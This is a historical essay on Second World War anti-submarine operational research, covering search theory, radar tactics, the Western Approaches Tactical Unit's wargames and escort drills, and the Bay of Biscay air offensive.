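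The law assumes clear air, a lookout who searches evenly in all directions, and a boat that hardly moves while the aircraft passes. It also assumes that the boat stays on the surface, although the ORS believed that most U-boats saw the aircraft first and dived.

Analysts had to treat radar the same way. The Operations Research Group's *ORG Summary Report* (1945) describes tests on a mock-up of a Schnorkel, which at most distances produced a blip on some scans of the radar and none on others, so there was no single detection range. The analysts measured the share of scans that produced a blip at each distance, assumed a number of blips that an operator needed to detect the target, and calculated a sweep width from these figures.

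### Random and orderly search

Suppose a U-boat is equally likely to be anywhere in an area *A*, and an aircraft with sweep width *W* flies a track of length *L*. Cut the track into *n* short pieces and scatter them over the area at random. (McCue (1990), in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, calls this "confetti" search.) Each piece sweeps *WL*/*n* square miles, so its chance of finding the boat is *WL*/(*nA*). The chance that every piece misses is

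$$\left(1-\frac{WL}{nA}\right)^{n}\rightarrow e^{-WL/A}$$

as the pieces become very small, and the chance of finding the boat is

$$P=1-e^{-WL/A}$$

This is Blackett's Poisson formula again. The boat is found *WL*/*A* times on average, and the exponential is the chance that it is never found. The formula therefore agrees with the density method, in which doubling the flying doubles the sightings. Some sightings are of boats that crews have already seen, so doubling the flying less than doubles the chance of finding a particular boat.

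The table gives that chance for an area of 10,000 square miles and a sweep width of five miles. The third column is for evenly spaced parallel tracks flown by a crew whose chance of detection follows the inverse cube law. The last column is for a perfect searcher who never misses a boat inside the strip or covers the same water twice.

| Track flown | Random search | Parallel tracks, inverse cube law | Perfect orderly search |
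|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 39% | 47% | 50% |
| 2,000 miles | 63% | 79% | 100% |
| 4,000 miles | 86% | 99% | 100% |
| 6,000 miles | 95% | nearly 100% | 100% |

In the random search, the first 2,000 miles give a 63 per cent chance of success, the next 2,000 add 23 percentage points, and the 2,000 after that add only 9. Searching in an orderly pattern helps most when the aircraft has flown just far enough to cover the area once.

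Aircraft could seldom search the Atlantic in such an orderly way. An aircraft at 130 knots needs more than 15 hours to fly 2,000 miles, and in that time a U-boat making 6 knots can travel over 90 miles, nearly the width of a square of this size. Navigation errors also left gaps between tracks that looked evenly spaced on the chart. The random formula was therefore a cautious estimate for planning, and often a realistic one. Morse reports that it also roughly describes people looking for a book on unordered shelves, scanning 100 to 200 books a minute.

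### Dividing the effort between two areas

Diminishing returns complicate the decision about where to send aircraft. Let *p* be the chance that the boat is in a given area and *E* the area that crews have already swept there, counting repeats. Sweeping one more square mile raises the chance of success by

$$\frac{p}{A}\,e^{-E/A}$$

The best plan sends the next aircraft to the area where this figure is highest. As crews search that area without success, the figure falls. When it reaches the level of the next-best area, the planner should split the search between the two areas so that their figures stay equal.

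In one example, a submarine has an 80 per cent chance of being in area X and a 20 per cent chance of being in area Y, and each area covers 10,000 square miles. With a sweep width of five miles, the planner should send every crew to X until they have flown a total of about 2,770 miles there. If they have found nothing by then, the submarine is equally likely to be in either area.

| How the planner divides the flying | Chance of success, 2,000 miles | Chance of success, 4,000 miles |
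|---|---|---|
| Equally | 39% | 63% |
| In proportion to the probabilities | 48% | 70% |
| All in area X | 51% | 69% |
| Best division | 51% | 71% |

With 4,000 miles, the best division gives area X about 3,390 and area Y about 610. A planner who simply followed the probabilities and split the flying 80 to 20 would do almost as well, but dividing it equally would be much worse. The calculation relies on the exponential formula, which does not suit every kind of search. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, later found a general rule for other detection curves.

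Better planning can make a larger difference in practice than in this example. OR/MS Today's *Search Theory* (2017) describes a later computer program that planned how American patrol aircraft searched for submarines in the Pacific. For a time, some planners used the program while others still worked by hand, and searches planned with the program were about twice as likely to succeed. If planners tended to use the program for easier searches, the true gain was smaller.

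Someone also has to supply the probability, in this case 80 per cent. Koopman objected to probabilities based on personal judgement, but Lawrence Stone, who extended the theory after the war, thought it hard to apply without them. Stone had seen such probabilities work in 1968, when the US Navy was looking for the sunken submarine *Scorpion*. Analysts turned several possible explanations for her loss into a map of probabilities, and searchers found the wreck within 200 yards of the most likely square. This was a single success with a stationary target, but there was no record of similar losses from which to calculate the probabilities instead.

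### When practice fell short of theory

Morse and Kimball compared the area that aircraft should have swept in an hour with the area their results implied. In theory an aircraft at 150 knots that sees U-boats ten miles away on either side sweeps 3,000 square miles an hour. The operational rate comes from the number of contacts *C*, the hours of searching *T* and an estimate of the number of U-boats present *N*:

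$$Q_{\text{op}}=\frac{C\,A}{T\,N}$$

In the Bay it was about 300 in the first half of both 1942 and 1943. Unlike Williams's density, *N* includes submerged boats. U-boats spent much of the day submerged, while most of the aircraft flew by day, which could explain a factor of five. That left a factor of two to be explained by tired lookouts and other failings. Morse and Kimball advised analysts not to worry about gaps of less than a factor of three, because the estimates were rough and the faults worth finding usually caused larger gaps.

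Comparing the area aircraft swept with the theoretical area could help explain a shortfall. In two of three neighbouring regions elsewhere, aircraft swept about a tenth of the theoretical area. Morse and Kimball attributed about half of that gap, on a logarithmic scale, to submarines being submerged, and part of the rest to poor lookout practice, since a crew might fly for six months without seeing a submarine. They cited evidence from similar work that devoting a tenth of its flying to well-planned practice could make a force two to four times as effective.

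In the third region the rate was lower by another factor of three, even among experienced squadrons. The analysts sorted the flying by distance from the coast and found that three-quarters of it was in an inshore zone and less than 1 per cent in the outermost zone, where an hour's search produced ten times as many contacts as inshore. The planners had noticed that most contacts occurred close to shore, which was true only because most aircraft were there. On that evidence they might well have moved even more flying inshore.

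A close match between theory and practice was also useful, because it showed that better lookouts could add little. A patrolling American submarine covered about 200 miles a day and could see a merchant ship at 15 to 20 miles, so in theory it swept 6,000 to 8,000 square miles a day. The operational figure was close to that in two regions. In a third it was much lower because enemy patrols kept the submarines under water, which was a reason to move some of them.

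Smaller changes could easily mislead. In one example, aircraft made 5, 6 and 6 contacts in three successive months, flying 520, 583 and 667 hours per contact. Chance easily accounts for this apparent steady decline in performance, because at a constant rate of contacts per hour flown, the expected numbers were 4.4, 5.9 and 6.7.

The ORS could check radar sets more directly by comparing the distances at which crews first detected targets. Early in 1942 it found that the sets in No. 502 Squadron, later the subject of the planned-flying trial, were considerably worse than any others. This was the only squadron properly trained for night work in the Bay, and its results had been disappointing. The Command withdrew it for new equipment within six weeks. The ORS could not always tell from these checks whether the cause was a bad set, poor maintenance, an unskilled operator or smaller targets, so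 it repeated them whenever a new type of radar arrived.

### How high to fly with radar

To compare squadrons that flew at different heights, the ORS adjusted every range to a height of 1,000 feet. It used the rule that range increases with the square root of height, which came from the Telecommunications Research Establishment, the developer of the RAF's radar. A contact at 12 miles from 4,000 feet therefore counted as one at six miles. Trials had roughly confirmed the rule up to 10,000 feet, and the air staff concluded that crews should fly high.

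Some squadrons disagreed. Waves also reflect radar, and these "sea returns" cluttered the centre of the screen. Crews said that at heights such as 5,000 feet the clutter extended beyond the range at which they could hope to detect a U-boat.

The ORS examined the operational contacts and found some support for the squadrons' view. Above about 500 to 1,000 feet, the pick-up range grew much more slowly than the square root of the height. The extent of the clutter, however, was proportional to the square root of the height. A blip was useful only between the edge of the clutter and the limit of the radar's range, so the best height was the one that made this belt of sea widest.

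The figures in the table are invented to show the effect. They are based on a pick-up range of ten miles and clutter extending three miles in a calm sea and five in a rough one, all at 1,000 feet. In the last two columns, the range above 1,000 feet grows only as the fifth root of the height.

| Height | Useful belt if the square-root rule holds, calm sea | Useful belt with slower growth, calm sea | Useful belt with slower growth, rough sea |
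|---|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 4.9 miles | 4.9 miles | 3.5 miles |
| 1,000 feet | 7.0 miles | 7.0 miles | 5.0 miles |
| 2,000 feet | 9.9 miles | 7.2 miles | 4.4 miles |
| 4,000 feet | 14.0 miles | 7.2 miles | 3.2 miles |
| 8,000 feet | 19.8 miles | 6.7 miles | 1.0 mile |

Under the square-root rule, a crew should climb as high as it can. With the slower growth, it gains almost nothing above 2,000 feet in a calm sea and loses by going above 1,000 feet in a rough one. The real results for ASV Mark II matched the slower growth, with little or no gain above 2,000 feet and a lower best height in rough seas or when the set was in poor condition.

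The trials had probably gone wrong because they measured maximum range, and their operators had an easier task than crews on patrol, whose average ranges on surfaced U-boats were only about 40 per cent of those in trials. Operational data also had a weakness, because an average range includes only the targets that operators noticed and so leaves out any boat completely hidden by clutter. Contacts per hour of flying at each height would have been a better test, though it would have needed far more data. The finding also casts some doubt on the earlier comparison of squadrons, since the square-root adjustment would have made any squadron that flew high look worse than it was.

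The ORS argued about this with the radar establishment and the Command's own signals staff until the autumn of 1942, when German receivers made Mark II much less useful anyway. The Command chose the height for later sets based on operational results.

### False contacts, uncertain densities and evasion

Many radar contacts vanished before the crew saw anything. Some were U-boats diving, while others were aircraft, fish or nothing in particular. In the autumn of 1943 the ORS found a way to estimate the proportions. False blips should depend only on the amount of flying, whereas real ones should also depend on the density of U-boats. For every 1,000 hours flown, the number of contacts *K* should be

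$$K=\frac{QE}{1{,}000}+b$$

where *Q* is the area swept per hour, *E* the number of surfaced U-boats per million square miles and *b* the number of false contacts. If crews make 8 contacts per 1,000 hours when *E* is 20, and 16 when it is 60, then *Q* is 200 square miles an hour and *b* is 4. Half the contacts in the first period were false, and a quarter of those in the second.

This works only if the density varies and everything else stays the same. A stormy month with few U-boats could produce more false blips and spoil the estimate. For centimetre-wave radar, the ORS used no data from after September 1943, because intelligence reported that U-boats were getting a new receiver in October.

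The densities also came from intelligence, and an unnoticed change in German habits could mislead the analysts. In the first example, suppose each U-boat cuts its time on the surface from 60 hours to 30. Sightings fall from 30 to 15. If the ORS still believes the old figure, it will calculate that search performance has halved and may blame the lookouts or the radar, although both are working as well as before.

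Koopman's basic formulas also assume that the target does not respond to the search. If a U-boat commander knew that all 2,000 miles of flying would be in area X, he would go to area Y and be safe. Dividing the flying equally, the worst plan in the earlier table, would give a 39 per cent chance of finding him wherever he went. The theory suits shipwrecked sailors better, since they want to be found, and according to *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory* it has been part of the American search and rescue manual since 1959. Evasion is much harder to handle, and the 2016 book on moving targets by Stone and two colleagues has only one chapter on targets that try to evade or help the searcher.

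Morse and Kimball calculated that, in the region with too much inshore flying, moving 2,000 flying hours a month to the outer zone would roughly double contacts if the submarines carried on as before. When the planners moved some of the flying, the submarines in the outer zone soon became warier, and contacts there fell to four or five per 1,000 hours, still about three times the inshore rate.

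## Wargames at the Western Approaches Tactical Unit

From early 1942, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit (WATU) used wargames to develop escort drills and teach them to officers. The games were played in Liverpool, at the headquarters that controlled the Atlantic escorts. A player took the part of the U-boat commander and could change plans in response to the escorts, which search formulas cannot easily allow for.

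The unit was the idea of Admiral Cecil Usborne, a former director of the navy's Tactical School at Portsmouth who had returned from retirement in November 1941 to assist the First Sea Lord. *Western Approaches Tactical Unit* (Carlson, 2025) reports that Usborne worried that escorts had no established doctrine and distrusted the aggressive methods of Commander Frederic Walker. Walker's group had just defended convoy HG 76, sinking four U-boats for the loss of two merchant ships, a destroyer and an escort carrier, but Usborne feared that Walker had been lucky.

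Luck alone is unlikely to explain the result at HG 76. In the 17 attacked convoys that Sternhell and Thorndike analysed, the defenders sank an average of 0.65 U-boats. Blackett's Poisson formula gives defenders with that average about a 1 in 220 chance of sinking four or more. But HG 76 also had a carrier, so the result did not prove that Walker's drills were sound.

Usborne chose Commander (later Captain) Gilbert Roberts to run the unit. Roberts was a gunnery specialist who had taught at the Tactical School from 1935 to 1937, but he had little experience of hunting submarines. The navy had discharged him in 1938 because of tuberculosis. His new commander-in-chief, Sir Percy Noble, told Roberts to carry on as long as he didn't bother Noble. Historic UK's *Wrens, Wargames and the Battle of the Atlantic* lists the first staff as Roberts, two other retired officers and eight members of the Women's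 Royal Naval Service, the Wrens. The navy had picked these women, aged 17 to 21, for their mathematical ability. In all, 66 Wrens served in the unit.

WATU worked separately from Blackett's operational research group at the Admiralty. Blackett's scientists looked for patterns in the records of many convoys, whereas Roberts and the Wrens could study how a single battle might have happened. They also taught their findings to the officers who would use them.

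The navy already used wargames before the war. Blackwell's synopsis of a book on them mentions rules from 1929 and a 1938 Admiralty game about defending Atlantic trade. In 1947 Roberts described a short game at the pre-war Tactical School that included submarines and convoys, but he later claimed that the school had ignored both.

### The game on the floor

The staff painted a grid on the brown linoleum floor of a large room, at a scale of ten inches to the nautical mile. A convoy 6,000 yards wide and 4,000 deep took up about 30 inches by 20. Asdic, which on average detected a submarine at 1,300 yards, reached only about six inches from an escort, so a U-boat had plenty of room to slip through.

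The officers playing the escorts stood behind canvas screens and watched through peepholes. Each turn, they had two minutes to decide on their orders and write them on a slip of paper. The Wrens collected the slips and worked out the moves from tables of speeds, turning circles, torpedo ranges and Asdic performance. At the scale of the floor, an escort at 15 knots would cover five inches in two minutes and a submerged U-boat at 4 knots little more than one.

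The Wrens drew the escorts' tracks in white chalk and the U-boats' in green, which the players could barely see against the brown floor from behind the screens. They told each player only what he could have seen or heard from his own ship. After the game, the officers could come out and follow the green lines to see where the U-boat had been while they were searching somewhere else, and Roberts went through their decisions with them. The Naval Review's *A Game of Birds and Wolves*, a review of Simon Parkin's 2019 book on the unit, draws the lesson that a commander's instinct was not reliable.

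The players who commanded the U-boats could see the whole floor because no screens blocked their view. No real U-boat commander knew so much, especially at night. This made the game a demanding test of an escort drill, but it could also make a difficult attack look easy.

### How Roberts arrived at Raspberry

Roberts began by asking escort commanders what happened when U-boats attacked. In the First World War, U-boats had usually fired at a convoy from outside and hit ships near the edge, but now ships in the middle were sinking too. On the wargame floor, the team tested ways a U-boat could reach those ships and escape, and only one worked.

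The U-boat approached from astern at night, on the surface. At 17 knots it gained ten miles an hour on a 7-knot convoy, and the escorts' lookouts mostly watched the sea ahead. Once it was among the merchant ships, the escorts could not distinguish it from them on radar. It fired at close range, dived and let the convoy pass overhead. A boat that stayed where it dived, in the middle of a convoy 4,000 yards deep, would be clear of the last ships in about eight and a half minutes.

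On this theory, the escorts should search behind the convoy. *Tactics and Operational Research in the Battle of the Atlantic in WWII* (Lloyd, 2021) describes Raspberry, the unit's first drill, as such a search, in which the escorts drop back at high speed and then zigzag up towards the rear of the convoy, searching with Asdic. But Carlson compared this account with the navy's printed convoy instructions and found that it fits Artichoke, a drill for daytime attacks by submerged U-boats. He traces the confusion to Roberts's unpublished memoirs, which Mark Williams used for his 1979 biography of Roberts.

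In the printed version of Raspberry, any escort that saw a ship torpedoed fired two white rockets and gave the codeword by radio. Escorts ahead of the convoy kept their course and fired star shells to light up the sea. One of the rear escorts swept astern. The others approached the convoy at 15 knots, turned near its edge and swept outwards for 10 to 12 minutes, also firing star shells, before returning to their stations. Jean Laidlaw, a Wren officer, suggested the name, meaning a rude noise aimed at Hitler.

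The lights could force a surfaced U-boat to dive, which made it much easier to hunt. In ten minutes, a surfaced boat at 17 knots can reach any point in a circle of about 25 square miles, while a submerged boat at 4 knots can reach only 1.4 square miles, and Asdic might then find it.

Walker's earlier drill, Buttercup, had the same aim. It sent the escorts to the side the attack seemed to have come from, and only the escort commander could order it. Raspberry covered the whole perimeter and started with an Asdic search, and any escort could order it. Carlson considers Raspberry a modified Buttercup, and two of Walker's biographers also link the drills.

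Searching all round was not necessarily better. Suppose Raspberry finds the U-boat half the time, and Buttercup puts twice as many escorts per mile on the side it searches. If that is the correct side, and the extra escorts search independently, Buttercup's chance of finding the boat is

$$1-(1-0.5)^2=0.75$$

Buttercup is then the better drill if the commander picks the correct side more than two-thirds of the time. Roberts could show in a wargame what happened when a commander chose the wrong side, but he needed reports from sea to find out how often that happened.

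### Later drills

Roberts took up his post on 23 February 1942 and briefed Usborne on the Raspberry drill in early April. The escorts of convoy OS 28 seem to have been the first to use it, in May. The unit continued to replay battles from the escorts' reports, and more drills followed, many named after fruit.

The Pineapple manoeuvre was for when one U-boat had attacked and another was probably about to. The escorts concentrated on the side from which they expected the second boat and tried to make it dive before it could fire. They also had to avoid lighting up the convoy for other U-boats while they searched for the first attacker. The navy had versions for different numbers of escorts and for attacks from ahead or astern.

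| Drill | Situation | Earlier or related drill |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry | A ship torpedoed at night | Walker's Buttercup |
| Banana | A ship torpedoed at night | Raspberry and Buttercup |
| Pineapple | Another attack expected | A Canadian drill, Major Hoople |
| Artichoke | A submerged attack by day | An American drill, Zombie |
| Beta Search | A U-boat that has just dived | Alpha Search, probably Walker's |

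Carlson concludes that WATU mostly refined other people's tactics and broke them down into steps that tired officers could learn. The navy rejected one of its proposals, a daytime drill called Gooseberry, in favour of Artichoke. In May 1943 it cancelled another, Raspberry, and replaced it with Banana, which still covered the whole perimeter but began with a visual search, as Walker's Buttercup had.

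### Training the escort officers

The unit's course ran from Monday to Saturday and combined lectures with games. Up to 50 officers attended at a time. About 5,000 took the course between March 1942 and July 1945, an average of about 28 a week.

Most escort commanders and their deputies came from the reserves, the Commonwealth navies and the navies of countries such as Norway, Poland and the Netherlands. Most were not regular naval officers, and many had no formal training in anti-submarine warfare. Lloyd and colleagues note that escorts rarely had time to practise together at sea. In the unit's wargames, an officer could make a mistake and try something else the next day without losing any ships.

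Sir Peter Gretton, one of the war's leading escort commanders, wrote that the course "made a number of very stupid officers really THINK". Another student, Nicholas Monsarrat, took the title of his novel *The Cruel Sea* from one of Roberts's stock phrases, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review*.

### Did U-boats fire from inside the convoy?

Lloyd and colleagues describe how the most successful U-boat commanders, the "aces", got through the escort screen and fired from among the merchant ships. Otto Kretschmer, the best known of them, had done this since 1940. Some aces also let the convoy pass and came out behind it. Roberts had therefore identified a real tactic, but the British had captured Kretschmer in 1941, well before the first game in Liverpool. As other aces died, their replacements were novices who could seldom manage such an attack.

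Carlson goes further and says that German documents and commanders' biographies contradict Roberts's assumptions that U-boats fired from inside the convoy and dived afterwards. He is probably right about the usual attack, but the claim is too strong if he means that no U-boat ever did this. Lloyd, who otherwise follows Roberts's story closely, also says that firing from outside the convoy was more common.

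Ships sunk in the middle of a convoy could have been torpedoed from outside it. A torpedo fired from 2,000 yards outside a convoy 6,000 yards wide has to run 5,000 yards to reach the centre. The U-boats' standard electric torpedo could run about 5,500 yards, and the steam-driven type could run 13,000 at its slowest setting. In 1940 the Admiralty's anti-submarine staff had considered long-range fire at whole convoys. If no attack from outside worked in WATU's wargames, the most likely reason is that its staff had assumed too short a torpedo range.

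Whether Roberts reasoned this way in 1942 is uncertain. The story comes from memoirs he wrote in poor health, mostly in the mid-to-late 1960s. The printed Raspberry sends most of the escorts outwards, which makes little sense if the U-boat is hiding among the merchant ships. Either Roberts was less sure of the theory in 1942 than he later remembered, or he designed the drill to cover other kinds of attack as well.

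The best choice of drill depended on the share of attacks that came from inside the convoy. If a search astern found 60 per cent of boats that had fired from inside the convoy but only 10 per cent of the others, while an all-round search found 30 per cent of both, the search astern would be better only if more than 40 per cent of attacks came from inside. Roberts could not determine the real share by replaying an attack from inside the convoy, however many times he did so.

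Even the detection rates depended on the rules and the umpire. In a famous story, Admiral Sir Max Horton, a former submariner who succeeded Noble in November 1942, played the U-boat against Janet Okell, a young Wren using Beta Search, and lost five times in a row. Carlson notes that Horton's biography tells the story differently, and believes that Roberts, as umpire, skewed the results. Beta Search used the same search pattern as the drill it replaced, which Roberts had called ill-conceived, except that the escort waited before turning towards the U-boat. Five straight wins would be impressive for such a small change only if Roberts umpired fairly.

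At the end of the war, Roberts questioned Admiral Eberhard Godt, Dönitz's deputy in the U-boat command. Godt said that the Germans had nothing like WATU, and that they had heard the word "Raspberry" but did not know what it meant. This suggests that they never developed a specific counter to the drill, though it does not show how well the drill worked.

### Did the unit win the battle?

In his subtitle, Parkin calls WATU's work *The Secret Game that Won the War*. Defence Online (2018), reporting on a re-creation of the game by government scientists, credits the Wrens with finding and modelling the response to the acoustic torpedo of September 1943. Roberts claimed that WATU designed the countermeasure, Step Aside, and sent it to the escorts in less than a day.

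Carlson attributes Step Aside to civilian engineers in another naval department. The commander-in-chief sent out a first draft of the tactic on 27 September, three days after the battle in which U-boats first used the acoustic torpedo against convoys. An escort that had detected a U-boat turned away at about 17 knots for three minutes, which took it some 1,700 yards to one side, and then slowed to 7 or 8 knots. The turn was meant to take the ship out of what was thought to be a single listening beam pointing straight ahead of the torpedo. The torpedo actually had two beams, angled to either side, so the turn could carry a ship into one of them. Carlson thinks the tactic worked mainly because a slow ship was too quiet for the torpedo to follow.

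Roberts also said that no escort that carried out Step Aside properly was ever hit. Carlson counted nearly two dozen escorts hit by acoustic torpedoes, and the American analysts counted more. Roberts's claim is almost impossible to disprove, because he could always say that a ship that was hit had carried out Step Aside incorrectly.

The heavy losses after May 1942 are also hard to reconcile with the idea that WATU's first drill, Raspberry, was decisive. Escorts had been using it for about six months when convoy SC 107 lost 15 ships, and the navy cancelled the drill in the month that the U-boats withdrew from the North Atlantic. However, losses might have been worse without it, and an all-round search could do little for escorts whose radar did not work.

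Lloyd and colleagues attribute the victory to years of gradual improvement in escort numbers, weapons, sensors, training, tactics and air cover. They still call WATU's tactics highly effective, but they rely on Williams and Parkin, who both drew heavily on Roberts's memoirs. The agreement among these books therefore adds little evidence beyond Roberts's own account.

Lloyd's thesis also credits WATU with the modelling that persuaded Churchill to provide support groups, extra warships that could hurry to a convoy under attack. The later article by Lloyd and colleagues instead credits a separate exercise by Captain Neville Lake, a staff officer at the same headquarters. Lake placed imaginary support groups among the real convoys and U-boat attacks of March 1943. He found that they would have had enough fuel and could have arrived in time to help every convoy attacked. Horton presented the results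 to the Cabinet's anti-U-boat committee on 17 March, and the support groups were provided afterwards.

Lake took the U-boat attacks from current events, so he did not have to guess how often or where they happened. But he had at most two and a half weeks of March to work with when Horton made his case. He also had to assume that the U-boats would have carried on attacking for as long as they did in reality. If they had fired and scattered at once, the groups might have arrived too late.

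Training is the strongest argument for WATU's importance. If officers attended at the average rate throughout, about 1,700 had taken the course by mid-May 1943, in time for the battles that drove the U-boats away. An analyst could have measured the effect by comparing convoys that faced packs of similar size in the same months, some with escort commanders who had taken the course and some with commanders who had not. This would have been possible only early on, while enough escort commanders had yet to take the course.

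## The Bay of Biscay offensive as a record of moves and countermoves

The real U-boat command often took weeks or months to respond to a new British method, whereas a player commanding the U-boats in a Liverpool wargame could change plans between turns. Both sides kept records of the Bay of Biscay offensive that show how much each response achieved.

Lorient, the first U-boat base on the Biscay coast, opened on 2 August 1940, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Boats from the French ports had to cross the Bay on the way out and back, and British aircraft began patrolling it in September 1941. It was one of the few places away from the convoys where aircraft could expect to find U-boats. McCue, using Dönitz's war diary, counts between 43 and 119 crossings a month in 1942 and 1943. Analysts knew the Bay's area and roughly how many U-boats crossed it, so they could use the density formula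 to calculate how much sea crews effectively searched per hour and notice when that rate changed.

The table divides McCue's monthly data at the main changes of method.

| Period | Main change | Flying hours | Sightings | Square miles swept per hour | U-boats sunk | Crossings that ended in a sinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 1942 | None | 1,700 | 17 | 270 | 0 | 0% |
| May–September 1942 | British night attacks with radar and searchlight | 14,650 | 138 | 240 | 3 | 1.0% |
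| October 1942–January 1943 | German receivers that detect radar | 15,230 | 61 | 60 | 1 | 0.3% |
| February–April 1943 | British radar on a new wavelength | 13,200 | 126 | 120 | 3 | 0.9% |
| May–July 1943 | U-boats surface by day and fight back | 19,950 | 239 | 160 | 24 | 9.2% |
| August–December 1943 | U-boats stay submerged as much as possible | 34,000 | 62 | 30 | 10 | 3.6% |

### The price of staying submerged

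A U-boat could make its crossing safer by making it slower. McCue gives four combinations from the wartime studies.

| Hours to cross the Bay | Hours on the surface |
|---|---|
| 30 | 30 |
| 42 | 21 |
| 71 | 14 |
| 125 | 13 |

Slowing the crossing from 30 hours to 71 more than halves the time a U-boat spends on the surface. Slowing it to 125 hours saves only one more hour, because the boat still has to recharge its batteries. Stephen Raushenbush, an American economist who studied the Bay for the US Navy in the winter of 1942–43, calculated that a boat could travel 51 miles on a full battery at 1¾ knots, which took about 29 hours. It then needed about seven hours on the surface to recharge.

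Without refuelling, a boat could stay at sea for about 40 days. Taking 125 hours instead of 42 to cross the Bay each way used up about a week more of that time. The journey beyond the Bay took as long as before, so the boat had about a week less to attack ships.

### The searchlight and the receiver

By December 1941 U-boat crews had learned to surface only at night. Radar could lead an aircraft to a U-boat in the dark but lost it in about the last mile, partly because the set could not switch from sending to receiving quickly enough to catch an echo from so close. Squadron Leader Humphrey Leigh, working outside official channels, developed his searchlight for this last mile. Joubert at first preferred a different light, but after two months he admitted his mistake, and in August 1941 Leigh got permission to start production. Night patrols with the Leigh Light and "metric" radar, which used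 waves about 1½ metres long, began in June 1942 or a few weeks earlier.

Crews found no more U-boats per hour than before. But 17 sightings are too few for a close comparison, and without night attacks the U-boats could have kept charging their batteries safely in the dark.

On 17 June Dönitz told his U-boat commanders to surface by day, when lookouts could see approaching aircraft. About a week later he ordered them to stay submerged as much as possible, but they gradually stopped doing so. In September U-boats began to carry Metox, a French receiver that the Germans had adapted to detect metric radar.

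A receiver like this has a natural advantage over radar. The radar pulse spreads out on its way to the U-boat, and the echo spreads out again on its way back. At a distance *R*, the strengths of the two signals are

$$P_{\text{at U-boat}}\propto\frac{1}{R^{2}},\qquad P_{\text{back at aircraft}}\propto\frac{1}{R^{4}}$$

McCue estimates that in service the radar detected a surfaced boat at about 5 miles, while Metox detected the radar at about 15. Koopman had worked out what such a warning costs the searcher. If the aircraft has a sweep width *W* against a boat without a receiver, and the receiver has a sweep width *W′* against aircraft, the aircraft's sweep width falls to

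$$W_{\text{effective}}=\frac{W^{2}}{\sqrt{W^{2}+W'^{2}}}$$

With 10 miles for the radar and 30 for the receiver, this comes to 3.2 miles, a loss of about two-thirds.

The area swept per hour in the Bay fell by three-quarters, but Metox was probably not the only cause. Winter had shortened the days, and American analysts found no similar effect around Trinidad. Metox may have helped mainly by giving U-boat crews the confidence to surface at night again, which was safer than surfacing by day.

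British planners also had to decide when to fly. If aircraft searched only at night, U-boats could surface by day, and the reverse. The planners aimed to make an hour on the surface equally dangerous at any time. With *F* for flying hours, *W* for sweep width, and *D* and *N* for the hours of daylight and darkness, this requires

$$\frac{F_{\text{day}}W_{\text{day}}}{D}=\frac{F_{\text{night}}W_{\text{night}}}{N}$$

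If the sweep width is 6 miles by day and 3.2 by night, and a December day has eight hours of light, the Command should do 79 per cent of its flying at night, even though its crews search less effectively then. This is a game-theoretic equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing only its own hours. Modeling Commons' *UBoats in the Bay of Biscay*, a later computer simulation, represents the campaign as many aircraft searching for many U-boats that try to evade them.

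### A radar the Germans could not detect

Early in 1943 Coastal Command began to receive "centimetric" radar, which used waves about 10 centimetres long that Metox could not detect. Coastal Command had asked that nobody use such radar over Europe first, because the Germans might capture a set. Bomber Command wanted it for navigation, and Churchill approved its request. On 2 February a bomber carrying a set crashed near Rotterdam, and according to Weapons and Warfare, German engineers rebuilt the set. The radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt had predicted that the Germans would have a receiver able to detect the radar within two or three months of its first use.

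The German navy took about six months to connect the captured radar set with its losses in the Bay. It first suspected infrared detectors, and then radio waves given off by Metox, its existing radar warning receiver. A British prisoner encouraged the second idea, and in August Dönitz told his boats to switch Metox off. An effective replacement, Naxos, did not reach the U-boats until October.

Raushenbush wanted to use the new radar on a large scale before the Germans could counter it. He argued that using it on only a few aircraft would give away the secret without doing much damage, as the first tanks had in 1916. Williams, by then at the Admiralty, had worked out a similar plan. The table compares their monthly forecasts with what happened.

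| | Raushenbush | Williams | May–July 1943, monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 260 | 260 | About 130 in mid-April |
| U-boat crossings | 150 | 150 | 87 |
| U-boats sunk | 25 | 22 | 8 |
| U-boats damaged | 34 | 22 | About 5 |

Raushenbush's forecast of sinkings per sortie was remarkably close, but his total was about three times too high because he assumed much more flying. He expected 260 aircraft to fly 7½ sorties each a month, or 1,950 in all, and his forecast works out at 1.3 sinkings per 100 sorties. From May to July, crews flew a total of between 1,700 and 2,000 sorties and sank 24 U-boats, or 1.2 to 1.4 per 100. The match was partly luck, since he had not expected the U-boats to stay on the surface and fight.

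### The argument over aircraft

Both plans needed more than 150 extra aircraft, which other forces would have to supply. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought the forecasts too optimistic. Since June 1942 Coastal Command had lost about 16 aircraft for every U-boat it sank in the Bay, and he expected the Germans to build a new receiver easily. He preferred to use aircraft to protect threatened convoys or, better still, to bomb German cities. Sir Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, said that giving up 190 bombers would halt the attack on Germany for four months.

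Air Marshal Sir John Slessor, who had taken over Coastal Command in February, also wanted to put threatened convoys first. Morse and Kimball's figures for late 1942, which McCue reviews, support this policy. They estimated that 100 sorties saved about 30 ships when flown to threatened convoys, five when flown in the Bay, three when flown to escort convoys regardless of threat, and one when flown to bomb U-boat bases. The figure for the Bay is probably too high. It is based on one U-boat sunk for every 200 sorties, but McCue's list of losses implies one for nearly 600, which would reduce the estimate from five ships to two or three.

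Two trials suggested what a concentrated effort could do. In Operation Enclose, in late March, aircraft patrolled a strip 140 miles wide, about as far as a U-boat could travel in 24 hours. Crews made 26 sightings in 1,300 flying hours, or one every 50 hours. In a repeat in April they made 11 in 980 hours, or one every 89 hours. But only 25 boats crossed during the second trial, compared with 41 during the first, and after allowing for this difference the sighting rates were almost equal. Aircraft sank one boat and damaged another in each trial. Weapons and Warfare takes this as a sign that the second was more efficient, but one sinking in each is too few to show that.

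On 31 March the Cabinet's anti-U-boat committee discussed the plans. Weapons and Warfare reports that Churchill thought even three or four sinkings a month in the Bay would be important, but he would not take the aircraft from bombing or convoy protection. He suggested asking the Americans. Slessor, annoyed that nobody had consulted him about the Admiralty's plan, called it "slide-rule strategy of the worst kind".

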